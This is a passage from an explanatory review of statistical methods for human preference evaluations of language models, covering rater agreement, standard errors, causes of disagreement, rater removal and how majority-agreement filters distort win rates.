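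For votes between two outputs, r equals kappa. With a kappa of 0.2 and five raters, the share of votes for A on an item has a reliability of 5 × 0.2 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.56.

| Kappa | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 |

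Lv and colleagues' kappa of 0.428 therefore corresponds to a reliability of 0.69 for the vote shares of their three-expert panels. *k-Rater Reliability* recommends reporting both the reliability of one rating, which describes the labelling process, and the reliability of the average, which describes the data people go on to use. The paper leaves open whether Landis and Koch's cut-offs should apply to averages.

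The formula applies to means, and according to the paper, no equivalent is known for majority votes. Kappa alone is not enough to calculate the reliability of a majority label, which depends on how p_i is distributed across items. Suppose about 72% of people prefer A on half of the items and about 72% prefer B on the rest. Kappa is 0.2, and majority labels from two panels of five would agree with a kappa of 0.54. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on a fifth of the items, half of them for A and half for B, and the population splits evenly on the others. Kappa is again 0.2, but the majority labels would also agree with a kappa of 0.2. Adding raters would not raise it, because the evenly split items have no majority to find. In both cases, the average of five votes has a reliability of 0.56.

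### The overall vote share

The vote share pools all items, so errors on single items largely cancel out. Its standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, depends on the number of items N, the number of raters per item n, the mean preference p̄ and kappa:

standard error = √[ p̄(1 − p̄)/(Nn) × (1 + (n − 1) × kappa) ]

The first part, p̄(1 − p̄)/(Nn), would be the whole variance if all the votes were independent. The second part, the design effect, corrects for the similarity of votes on the same item. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* (Martin, Girling and colleagues, 2016) uses the same correction for medical trials that assign whole doctors' practices to a treatment. Patients at one practice tend to resemble each other, so a second patient from the same practice adds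 less information than one from another practice. In a preference study, the item corresponds to the practice, and kappa is the correlation between two votes on it.

Take a study with 500 items, three raters per item and a vote share of 55%.

| Kappa | Standard error of the vote share | Equivalent number of independent votes | Chance that two raters pick the same output | Reliability of an item's vote share |
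|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 points | 1,071 | 60% | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 points | 577 | 90% | 0.92 |

Higher agreement between raters makes the result for each item far more reliable but the overall vote share less precise. When raters nearly always agree, the second and third votes on an item mostly repeat the first, so 1,500 votes on 500 items give little more information about the overall share than 500 votes, one per item. Extra votes on an item add more information when raters often disagree.

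Rearranging the formula shows where the error comes from:

variance of the vote share = p̄(1 − p̄) × [ kappa/N + (1 − kappa)/(Nn) ]

The kappa/N term comes from the choice of items, and only more items can reduce it. At a kappa of 0.8, an unlimited number of raters on the same 500 items would lower the standard error only from 2.1 to 2.0 points. At a kappa of 0.2, it would fall from 1.5 to 1.0. With a fixed total of 1,500 votes, the most precise design is one vote on each of 1,500 items, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points at any kappa.

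Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion with professional translators who marked errors in machine translations. Rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. In their data, agreement on single items can also be a poor guide to agreement overall. When pairs of raters ranked the systems on one document at a time, the average rank correlation was 0.40 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Chinese. Across all the documents they shared, it was 0.69 and 0.85, so the English–Chinese raters agreed less on single documents but more overall.

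*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that whether it helps more to add items or ratings per item depends on the measure. Adding items helped most when the measure counted the items on which each model came closer to the human ratings, while adding ratings per item helped most when the measure was the average size of the models' errors. With the second measure, even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each. Researchers who collect only one vote per item cannot measure agreement unless they collect extra votes on a subset of the items.

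The formula requires kappa calculated from votes coded by system. In the example where 80% of people prefer A on every item, that kappa is 0, while arbitrary labels give 0.36. Using 0.36 would make the standard error 31% too large with three raters. Some statistical packages also report an intraclass correlation after fitting a logistic model. This correlation describes an unobserved continuous scale rather than the votes, and Martin and colleagues warn against using it in the design effect. With balanced votes, a value of 0.3 on that scale corresponds to a kappa of about 0.2.

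Low agreement is still not desirable. The comparison between kappas of 0.2 and 0.8 holds the vote share at 55%, but careless voting lowers kappa and also pulls the vote share towards 50%. Suppose attentive raters would give A 60% of the votes with a kappa of 0.4, but 30% of all votes, scattered at random, are blind clicks. Kappa falls to 0.19 and the standard error from 1.7 to 1.5 points. The vote share also falls to 57%, which is 4.7 standard errors above 50% instead of 5.9, so the evidence that A is better is weaker.

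### Votes by the same rater

The formula treats raters as interchangeable, but each of them usually judges many items. A rater who likes long answers will favour the wordier system again and again, so votes by the same rater are correlated as well. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) gives a variance formula for data of this kind, such as films and the customers who rate them. Applied to a preference study, it adds a term to the design effect:

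1 + (n − 1) × kappa + (m − 1) × rater correlation

Here m is the number of votes per rater, and the rater correlation is the correlation between two votes for or against system A by the same person on different items. Even a small rater correlation matters, because m is often large. In the study with 500 items and a kappa of 0.2, suppose 30 raters cast 50 votes each and the rater correlation is 0.02. Raters' personal preferences for A then vary around 55% with a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.0 points. If 300 raters cast five votes each, the standard error is only 1.6 points. Adding items judged by the same 30 people cannot remove the error that comes from differences between raters.

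Researchers can allow for the correlation between votes on the same item, and between votes by the same rater, by bootstrapping. This means drawing many new data sets from the original votes, with replacement, and measuring how much the vote share varies between them. The usual shortcut of drawing single votes ignores both correlations. Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap instead draws items and raters separately, then keeps the drawn raters' votes on the drawn items. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that if the draw includes a rater twice and an item three times, that rater's vote on that item counts six times.

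No bootstrap is exact for such data, and Owen's version errs on the side of caution. He describes it as only mildly conservative when there are many votes per item and per rater and random noise does not dominate. A preference study with three raters per item and low kappa meets neither condition. His approximations give these results for the example with 30 raters:

| Method | Standard error of the vote share |
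|---|---|
| Draw single votes | 1.3 points |
| Draw items, with all their votes | 1.5 points |
| Draw items and raters separately | 2.7 points |
| Draw items and raters separately, then subtract twice the variance from drawing single votes | 2.0 points |

The last method, a correction that Owen suggests, gives the correct figure here, but it can produce a negative variance in small data sets. Without the correction, the error bars are about a third too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow.

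Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much keeping track of raters matters. They simulated comparisons between a model and a slightly worse copy, using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each item and 0.045 when they kept the same raters across items. Many researchers use 0.05 as the cutoff for significance, so ignoring raters made a borderline finding look fairly secure. On a set of social media comments rated in batches, four of the eight measures needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500 to reach significance when the simulation accounted for the batches. The study tested no budgets between 1,000 and 2,500 ratings, so the fivefold increase is approximate.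 These were ratings of single texts, but votes between two outputs can cluster by rater in the same way.

A mixed model is the main alternative to resampling. It estimates the overall preference together with how much raters and items vary around it. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, asked listeners whether they would rather talk to a synthetic voice or to the actor who had originally spoken the same words. Their model accounts for each listener's own view of each system, which makes that listener's votes correlated. Listeners chose the most popular system 49% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 57%. This figure is based on about 490 votes, and if they were independent, the interval would run only from about 45% to 53%. The interval is wider partly because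 each system used eight voices, some much more popular than others.

The basic estimate from a mixed model of two-option votes is the preference of a typical rater on a typical item, which is usually further from 50% than the share of all votes. If raters and items vary a good deal (a combined variance of 2 on the model's logistic scale), a 66% preference for a typical rater and item corresponds to about 62% of all votes. Girard and colleagues state which of the two figures they report for each experiment, and other papers should do the same.

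### Repeating the study with new raters

Low agreement makes a repeat study match the first less closely if it uses the same items, but more closely if it uses new ones. In the example with 500 items and three raters each, two studies with the same items and different raters would typically differ by 1.6 points at a kappa of 0.2 and 0.8 points at a kappa of 0.8. If the second study also uses new items, the typical difference is 2.1 points at a kappa of 0.2 and 2.9 points at a kappa of 0.8. These figures leave out the rater correlation. With 30 raters per study and a correlation of 0.02, the 1.6-point difference becomes 2.4 points.

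All of these calculations assume that the new raters come from the same population as the old ones, and no standard error accounts for a change of population. *PLURAL* (2026) compared a language model intended to reflect the values of different countries with an unmodified one. In a mixed-model analysis, people preferred the modified model an estimated 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan, but 58% in Brazil, where the preference was not significantly above chance.

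Repeating the votes with another group of raters tests a result directly. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends doing this at different times and in different settings, then checking whether the combined scores for each item correlate across repetitions and whether individual raters from different groups agree. It measures agreement between individual raters with cross-kappa, a statistic from *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) that works like kappa but compares only votes from different groups. A low kappa within each group is not a sign that the groups differ. If kappa is 0.3 within each group and cross-kappa is also 0.3, raters agree as well with the other group as with their own. If cross-kappa is 0.1, the groups favour different outputs.

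However, cross-kappa can be almost as high as the kappa within each group even when the two groups prefer different systems. Suppose A gets 40% of the votes in one group and 60% in the other, and its share is 20 points higher in the second group on every item. If kappa is 0.3 within each group, cross-kappa is still 0.28. Researchers who repeat a study should therefore also compare the vote shares directly.

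## Finding out why the raters disagree

Raters may disagree because some were careless, the two outputs were nearly equal, the question was unclear, individuals have different tastes, or the panel mixed groups of people who want different things. All five causes lower kappa, so researchers can't identify the cause from kappa alone. The cause matters because researchers can replace careless raters or rewrite an unclear question, but they can't fix a difference of taste.

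| Cause | If the same rater votes again | Most direct check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The vote often changes, even on easy items | Items with an obvious answer | Raters who skim but notice glaring faults |
| Near-equal outputs | The vote often changes, mainly on close items | A tie option or a confidence rating | Some raters call ties far more readily than others |
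| Unclear question | The vote may or may not change | Adding the missing context | The added context may also favour one system |
| Individual taste | The vote usually stays the same | Repeat judgements | A lasting misunderstanding looks the same as taste |
| Different groups | The vote usually stays the same | Agreement within and between groups | Groups that nobody recorded |

Most of these checks require knowing who cast each vote. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the data sets used for RLHF, the training of language models on human feedback, do not reliably include rater IDs.

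### Comparing raters with themselves

People don't always give the same answer twice, and disagreement between people has to be read against this inconsistency. Let q be the chance that one particular rater chooses A on one particular item, so that p_i is the average of q over all raters. If votes are independent, the same rater gives the same answer twice with probability 1 − 2q(1 − q), and two different raters agree with probability 1 − 2p_i(1 − p_i). Averaging both over raters and items gives

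repeat agreement − raw agreement = 2 × variance of q between raters of the same item

The difference is zero if all raters of an item have the same q, and grows as their preferences diverge. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of items, and a single rater repeats an earlier choice on 80%. The two raters disagree on 30% of items, but would still disagree on 20% if their preferences were identical. Lasting differences between people therefore account for 10 of the 30 points, or one third of the disagreement. If raters always repeated their choices, such differences would account for all of it.

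The calculation has two weaknesses. Raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, so the repeat should come much later. A rater can also consistently misunderstand the task. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Both would pass a repeat test, even though clearer instructions might have removed their disagreement.

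Few preference studies ask raters to judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who returned after three days preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 78%, and allowing for the small number of people would widen it. The researchers had selected pairs of responses that differed substantially, so near-identical responses probably don't explain the changed preferences.

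That 68% is lower than the three-quarters agreement typical between different people, but the two figures aren't comparable. The typical figure covers only cases where both raters picked a winner, whereas in this study, a switch to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat the choice. Participants also judged answers to their own queries, so nobody else voted on the same items and the formula can't be applied. Still, the result shows that a single vote can be an unreliable record of what one person prefers.

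Participants repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (74%) and 17 of 29 slight ones (59%). This gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it is weak evidence that slight preferences are less stable than strong ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15–20 repeats per rater. Even 20 repeats are too few to measure one rater's consistency precisely, since a rater whose true consistency is 75% could easily score between 56% and 94%. Pooling the repeats of all raters gives a much better estimate of the overall inconsistency in the study.

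### Careless raters

Researchers usually test for carelessness by including items with an obvious answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5. Some pairs were identical, and raters gave these the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgements. Identical pairs also work in a preference study that allows ties. They have no right answer if raters must choose one output, so researchers then need a pair in which one output is plainly broken or off-topic.

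Passing an attention check shows that a rater looked at the outputs, but not that the rater read both closely. Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who passed attention checks still gave inconsistent ratings. A short completion time can show that a rater voted faster than anyone could read, but a long one may only mean that the rater left the page open.

Careless votes pull the vote share towards 50%, so researchers have good reason to remove them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 judgements (16%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

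### Outputs that are nearly equal

If two outputs are nearly equal, even attentive raters may have no preference, or one so weak that it changes on a second reading. A tie option lets them record this. Casu and colleagues found that in 63% of the disagreements between their raters, one rater chose a tie and the other chose an answer. When both raters chose an answer, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68, compared with an alpha of 0.47 when ties were counted.

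When raters must choose one of the two options, researchers can also ask how confident they are or how large the difference is. If raters disagree mainly on items where most of them report little confidence, the likely cause is that the options are nearly equal. Disagreement between confident raters suggests that their tastes differ or that they read the question differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues give an extreme example of a rating that reflects little real opinion. In PRISM, a data set of rated chatbot conversations, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's score for identical content changed by at least 15 points, and attributed 25 of them to "non-attitudes", a survey-research term for answers given without an underlying opinion. They picked these cases because the score had changed,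 so the cases don't show how common non-attitudes are. They also classified the cases themselves, by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

### Unclear questions and written reasons

A prompt can leave out information that determines which answer is better. "Is coffee good for you?" has a different best answer for someone with high blood pressure. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by adding the missing context as follow-up questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Three raters judged each comparison, and different raters saw the versions with and without context.

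Giving human raters context raised agreement between them by about three to five percentage points and sometimes changed which model won. A clearer question may not explain all of this gain, because raters who saw the context also had to check each response against every requirement in it, which could raise agreement on its own. The gain was modest, which suggests that missing context was only one of several causes of disagreement.

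Written reasons can show whether raters applied different criteria. Malaviya and colleagues found that raters with context cited style roughly five to seven points less often when justifying their choices. But people can write convincing reasons for choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain each choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly presented the response they had rejected as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and many praised the response they had rejected.

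The undetected explanations were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write, so neither length nor writing time would have exposed them. Reasons do carry some information, because some of these explanations still matched the original choice. A stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis to test against the rater's other votes. A rater who says brevity decided the choice, for example, should usually choose the shorter output in other pairs.

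*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a stricter way to use reasons. Four annotators labelled whether one sentence followed from another, explained their labels, and later judged all the explanations, including their own. The paper counts a label as an error only if none of the annotators who chose it still accept their own explanations, so researchers don't have to guess which labels were mistakes. Wu's experiment suggests this method may miss some errors, because people readily defend reasons that don't reflect how they chose.

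### Differences of taste

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how hard it is to prove that raters disagree because of taste. Seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason before answering and the other from a model without that training. Two students chose the same story only 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.038. The paper concludes that the students mostly applied different but coherent standards.

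Some of the evidence in the paper is weak. The paper cites three pairs on which all seven students agreed as a sign that they could recognise a clear difference, but if all seven had flipped coins, about one of the 60 pairs would still have been unanimous. It also notes that each student's overall choice usually matched their answer about some specific quality, such as engagement or empathy. For six of the seven, the closest match had a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. But each student answered all these questions together, so a student who picked a story on a whim could have answered the rest to fit.

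The differences between the students' overall records are more convincing. One student chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. If all seven had been equally likely to choose the reasoning model's story, the highest and lowest figures would typically differ by about 17 percentage points, not 43, so the students clearly differed in which kind of model they liked. The study had no repeats and no tie option, so it is unknown how much of the remaining disagreement was indifference. The paper acknowledges that the forced choice may have turned indifference into preference.

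If differences in taste cause much of the disagreement, raters should agree more on subjects where they can check the content. In the research-report study by Lv and colleagues, kappa was highest for law and lowest for the arts, corresponding to raw agreement between two experts of about 75% and 67%. Kappa was also well above the daily life figure (0.371) for science and technology (0.476). This order fits an explanation based on taste, although the reports may also have been closer in quality in some subjects.

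### Different groups of raters

If raters disagree because they come from different groups, such as experts and crowd workers, cross-kappa (agreement between raters from different groups) will be clearly lower than the kappa within each group, or the groups' vote shares will differ.

Group membership often explains less than researchers expect. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, and 6.9% once the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. These are shares of the total variance, which was increased by the researchers' deliberate choice of prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful. The traits would account for a larger share of the disagreement about any one prompt.

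*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a model that separates item difficulty from the lasting tendencies of individual raters and from patterns of agreement between particular raters, without relying on known groups. In its case study, most of the disagreement came from individual tendencies and these patterns rather than from ambiguous items. Similar patterns in a preference study could reveal groups that the researchers hadn't thought to record.

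### What *Diverging Preferences* found

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to classify disagreements about language model outputs. It covers two data sets that developers use to train models. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 items and could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 items, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference in scores, treating one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. They also restored the items with high disagreement that the published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

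An item counted as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. About 39% of items in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Raters significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of items in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The 39% and 24% are hard to compare, because the data sets recorded preferences differently and a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter. The figures also don't show that the raters' opinions differed. If four raters all preferred the same response on every item, but one vote in ten was a slip, they would still split on 34% of items. Slips at that rate could produce many of the split votes, but they can't be the whole explanation, since they would leave kappa at about 0.64 with balanced labels.

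To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging items from each data set and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 more items from each data set to check that they could apply the list consistently.

| Cause | What raters could disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
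| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
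| Comply or refuse | Whether answering is better than refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a flaw in a response matters, if noticed | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement on an item can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater error, and that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of it. They also propose removing divisive prompts from benchmarks in which an automated judge evaluates language models' responses.

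The table shows that the items usually contained a plausible reason for disagreement, but not that this reason decided the votes. The researchers inferred the causes from the items and did not ask the raters. A large difference in length between two responses is a plausible cause, but many items on which raters agreed may contain the same difference. The paper gives no matching figures for those items, so readers can't tell whether length differences are more common where raters disagreed. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

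The list also has no category for a rater who misread an output or clicked carelessly, so this method could not have found such cases. "Errors" refers to hallucinations and other flaws in the responses. Some raters may notice a false statement and forgive it, but others will have missed it, and a vote based on that oversight is a mistake. The 14% and 24% therefore include both differences in taste and mistakes by raters. With samples this small, the 24% is uncertain by about 8 to 12 points either way.

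The conclusion is plausible but unproven. The data sets could support a better test, because MultiPref's 189 raters judged an average of about 225 items each. If raters disagree because they have different preferences about verbosity, some should consistently favour longer responses and others shorter ones. Asking raters to judge the same items again would then show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from individual raters being inconsistent.

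### Removing raters

Removing a rater changes whose preferences the study measures, whereas removing contested items keeps every rater but changes the questions used to compare the systems. Researchers who remove a rater lose that person's votes on easy and hard items alike, but usually keep the same set of items. The effect on the result depends on why they removed the rater.

A failed attention check is a good reason to drop a rater because it doesn't depend on which system the rater prefers, whereas disagreement with the majority is a poor reason. Suppose eight of ten raters always prefer system A's short answers and two always prefer system B's long ones. A's vote share is 80%, and raw agreement, the share of rater pairs who agree, is 64%. If the researchers drop the two raters in the minority as unreliable, both figures rise to 100%, although all ten raters were careful and consistent.

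Casu and colleagues left out a rater who agreed with the other five at 0.49, while those five agreed among themselves at 0.56. Even if all six had been equally reliable, the rater with the lowest agreement would typically have fallen at least 0.04 short by chance on 120 items, so the gap of 0.07 is weak evidence that this rater was worse. A failed repeat test or attention check would have been a stronger reason to leave the rater out.

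Researchers can also recompute the result with each rater left out in turn, to see whether it depends on one person. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people compared research proposals written by language models, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.238. Removing any one rater left the order of the models unchanged. In the short-story study, removing one rater moved the overall vote share by at most 4.1 points. These checks show that neither result depended on a single rater, but they can't detect a bias that most raters share.

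Ghafouri and colleagues report a much larger effect from removing many raters at once. According to their abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by more than 13 points out of 100. They used the PluriHarms data, in which people rated single prompts rather than comparing outputs.

The details in the paper support a smaller effect than the headline figure. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The 17 reversals are 11% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. The headline figure may combine both comparisons, since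 the two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150. The figure would also match 17 reversals if the simulation covered only about 91 prompts, but the appendix gives no total.

The 13-point figure has a similar problem. It is the difference between the average ratings of two equal halves, so removing one half moves the overall average by only half as much, or about 6.6 points.

The definition of "inconsistent" matters even more. The paper measured how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. These raters were not asked to judge the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues had chosen prompts to cover the whole range from benign to harmful, so someone who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 will look less consistent than someone who rates both 80, even though the first rater may be paying closer attention.

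Raters with low variation also gave higher harm ratings on average, so keeping only them selects a stricter panel. That panel would give more "harmful" verdicts even if every removed rating had been careful and stable. The experiment shows that removing raters by a rule related to their opinions can change the labels, but it doesn't show that the removed ratings were noise.

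## How keeping only majority-agreed items changes a win rate

Keeping only the items on which raters agree usually overstates the leading system's lead, and it can also make the losing system look like the winner. The effect depends on the rule for what counts as agreement, the number of raters and how much preferences vary from item to item.

### Which items each rule removes

A strict-majority rule removes no items when an odd number of raters make a forced choice. Stricter rules remove different items depending on the number of raters.

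| Share of raters who must agree | Three raters | Four raters | Five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | removes nothing | removes 2–2 | removes nothing |
| At least 60% | removes nothing | removes 2–2 | removes nothing |
| At least two-thirds | removes nothing | removes 2–2 | removes 3–2 |
| At least 80% | removes 2–1 | removes 2–2 and 3–1 | removes 3–2 |
| All | removes 2–1 | removes 2–2 and 3–1 | removes 3–2 and 4–1 |

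An agreement threshold can sound demanding but exclude no items. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) requires at least 60% agreement, which means at least two of three raters must agree. If the raters have to choose between two outputs, at least two will always pick the same one, so every item passes.

More options make a majority harder to reach. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents ask for permission when they should, uses three annotators and two versions of each label. The annotators always reach a majority when the label has two options, but may not when it has four. The paper analyses both versions on 149 of its 156 scenarios so that all its results cover the same set.

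Unanimity becomes a much stricter rule as the panel grows. *VizCommender* (Oppermann, Kincaid and Munzner, 2020) showed people the text from three data visualisations and asked which of two was closer in meaning to the third. Twenty-five people judged each item, and they were unanimous on 37 of the 135 items (27%). Fleiss' kappa was 0.544, which implies that random panels of three would have been unanimous on about two-thirds of the same items if the votes across all items were split evenly between the two options.

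Oppermann and colleagues also sorted the items into 92 with high consensus and 43 with low consensus. An item counted as high-consensus if at least 80% of people gave the same answer and that answer matched the one a researcher had chosen beforehand. The second condition would be risky as a filter in a preference study, because it would remove items on which most raters disagree with the researcher.

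### Why the leader's win rate rises

In the ten-item example, system A has 63% of the votes, wins 70% of the items by majority and wins three of the four unanimous items (75%). The figure rises from 63% to 70% because majority labels ignore the margin, and from 70% to 75% because the filter removes the six split items, of which A won only four. With four items left, the 95% confidence interval for the 75% win rate runs from 19% to 99%.

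If a paper gives the majority win rate, the filtered win rate and the share of items kept, readers can calculate how A did on the removed items:

win rate on removed items = (majority win rate − share kept × filtered win rate) / (1 − share kept)

For the ten items, this gives (0.70 − 0.40 × 0.75) / 0.60 = 0.67. Without the share kept, the calculation is impossible.

The increase can be much larger in a study with many items. Suppose that every item has the same preference probability p. All n raters choose A with probability pⁿ and all choose B with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A unanimity filter therefore keeps a share pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ of the items, and the odds that A wins a retained item are

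filtered odds = [p / (1 − p)]ⁿ

The filter raises A's odds to the power of the number of raters. A 55% preference means odds of 1.22 to 1. With three raters these become 1.83 to 1, or 65%, and with five they become 2.73 to 1, or 73%.

| Preference for A on every item | Majority win rate, five raters | Filtered win rate, three raters (items kept) | Filtered win rate, five raters (items kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
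| 50% | 50% | 50% (25%) | 50% (6%) |
| 55% | 59% | 65% (26%) | 73% (7%) |
| 60% | 68% | 77% (28%) | 88% (9%) |
| 70% | 84% | 93% (37%) | 99% (17%) |
| 80% | 94% | 98% (52%) | 99.9% (33%) |

In the last row, one person in five prefers B, but B wins only one in a thousand of the items on which all five raters agree. A reader who saw only the filtered result would conclude that almost nobody prefers B.

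Milder filters have the same effect to a lesser degree. If one output wins an item by a margin of m votes, the odds that the winner is A are [p / (1 − p)]ᵐ. With a 55% preference and five raters, A wins 55% of the 3–2 items, 65% of the 4–1 items and 73% of the 5–0 items. A percentage threshold becomes stricter as the panel grows, because the same percentage requires a larger margin. With 25 raters, an 80% rule requires a margin of at least 15 votes. The rule would keep about 1% of the items, and A would win at least 95% of those.

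### The same votes select the items and decide the winner

Statisticians call this problem selection on the outcome. Researchers use the same votes to choose which items to keep and to calculate the win rate. If 55% of people prefer A on every item, five raters will agree unanimously on some items by chance, and they will choose A more often than B. On those items, a new panel would still give A only 55% of the votes on average.

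A weighted coin behaves in the same way. Suppose it lands heads 55% of the time, and someone tosses it in sets of five and counts only the sets in which all five tosses match. Of the counted sets, 73% will be heads, even though the coin's bias hasn't changed.

Researchers can hold out one rater at a time to avoid using the same votes both to select items and to calculate the win rate. They keep the items on which the other raters agree and count only the held-out rater's vote. *DelegationBench* uses this design to check how well each annotator agrees with the other two, and the design also works for win rates.

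In the ten-item example, each unanimous item qualifies three times, once for each rater held out, which gives nine held-out votes for A and three for B. A split item qualifies only when the dissenting rater is held out, so the four items that A won 2–1 add four votes for B, and the two that it lost 1–2 add two votes for A. In total, A gets 11 of 18 held-out votes, or 61%. The held-out method selects items using two raters instead of three, so it covers slightly different items from the unanimity filter. But 61% is close to A's 63% share of all votes and well below the 75% it gets after filtering, which suggests that most of the filter's effect comes from counting the same votes used to select the items.

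### How a filter can reverse the winner

Raters' preferences usually differ from item to item, and a majority-agreement filter is more likely to keep items on which those preferences are strong. The resulting change in the mix of items can favour either system.

Suppose A is far better on a few items and slightly worse on the rest. On 15% of the items, 95% of people prefer A, and on the other 85%, only 40% do. This could happen if B sometimes stops halfway through an answer but otherwise writes a little better. With five raters per item, A gets 48% of the votes and wins 42% of the items by majority, so B is ahead on both measures, but A wins 65% of the items on which all five raters agree.

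| Result of the vote | Share of items | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 49% | 40% |
| 4–1 | 32% | 30% |
| 5–0 | 19% | 65% |
| All items | 100% | 42% |

The reversal happens because panels agree more often on the items that strongly favour A. Five raters are unanimous on 77% of those items, but on only 9% of the others. As a result, the items that strongly favour A make up 61% of what the filter keeps, although they are 15% of the study.

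Even when the systems and people's preferences stay the same, the result also depends heavily on the agreement threshold and the panel's size. If the researchers required four of five raters to agree, A would win 44% of the retained items and B would still be ahead. If they required unanimity, A's filtered win rate would be 50% with three raters, 65% with five and 82% with seven.

Counting held-out votes would not fix this. If new raters judged the items on which the first five were unanimous, they would give A 73% of the votes, even further from its overall 48%. The original votes give A a smaller share because B wins most of the unanimous items on which people prefer it only slightly. In this example, filtering changes the mix of items in A's favour, while counting the votes used to select them helps B.

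Kappa in the example is only 0.15, but a reversal is also possible at ordinary levels of agreement. If 95% of people prefer A on 30% of the items, and 30% of people prefer it on the other 70%, kappa is 0.35 and A gets just under half of the votes. But A wins 53% of the items on which three raters all agree, and 67% of those on which five raters all agree.

If most people prefer A on every item, whether or not the size of the majority varies, keeping only unanimous items exaggerates A's lead but, apart from chance, can't reverse it. If most people prefer A on some items and B on others, the filtered result depends on which system wins more items by a large majority. A system that wins most items by small majorities can then lose most of its lead or fall behind.

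### Dropping ties

When raters can choose a tie, researchers can also filter the votes by leaving out ties and calculating the win rate from the rest. They can instead count each tie as half a win for each system, as in *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses.

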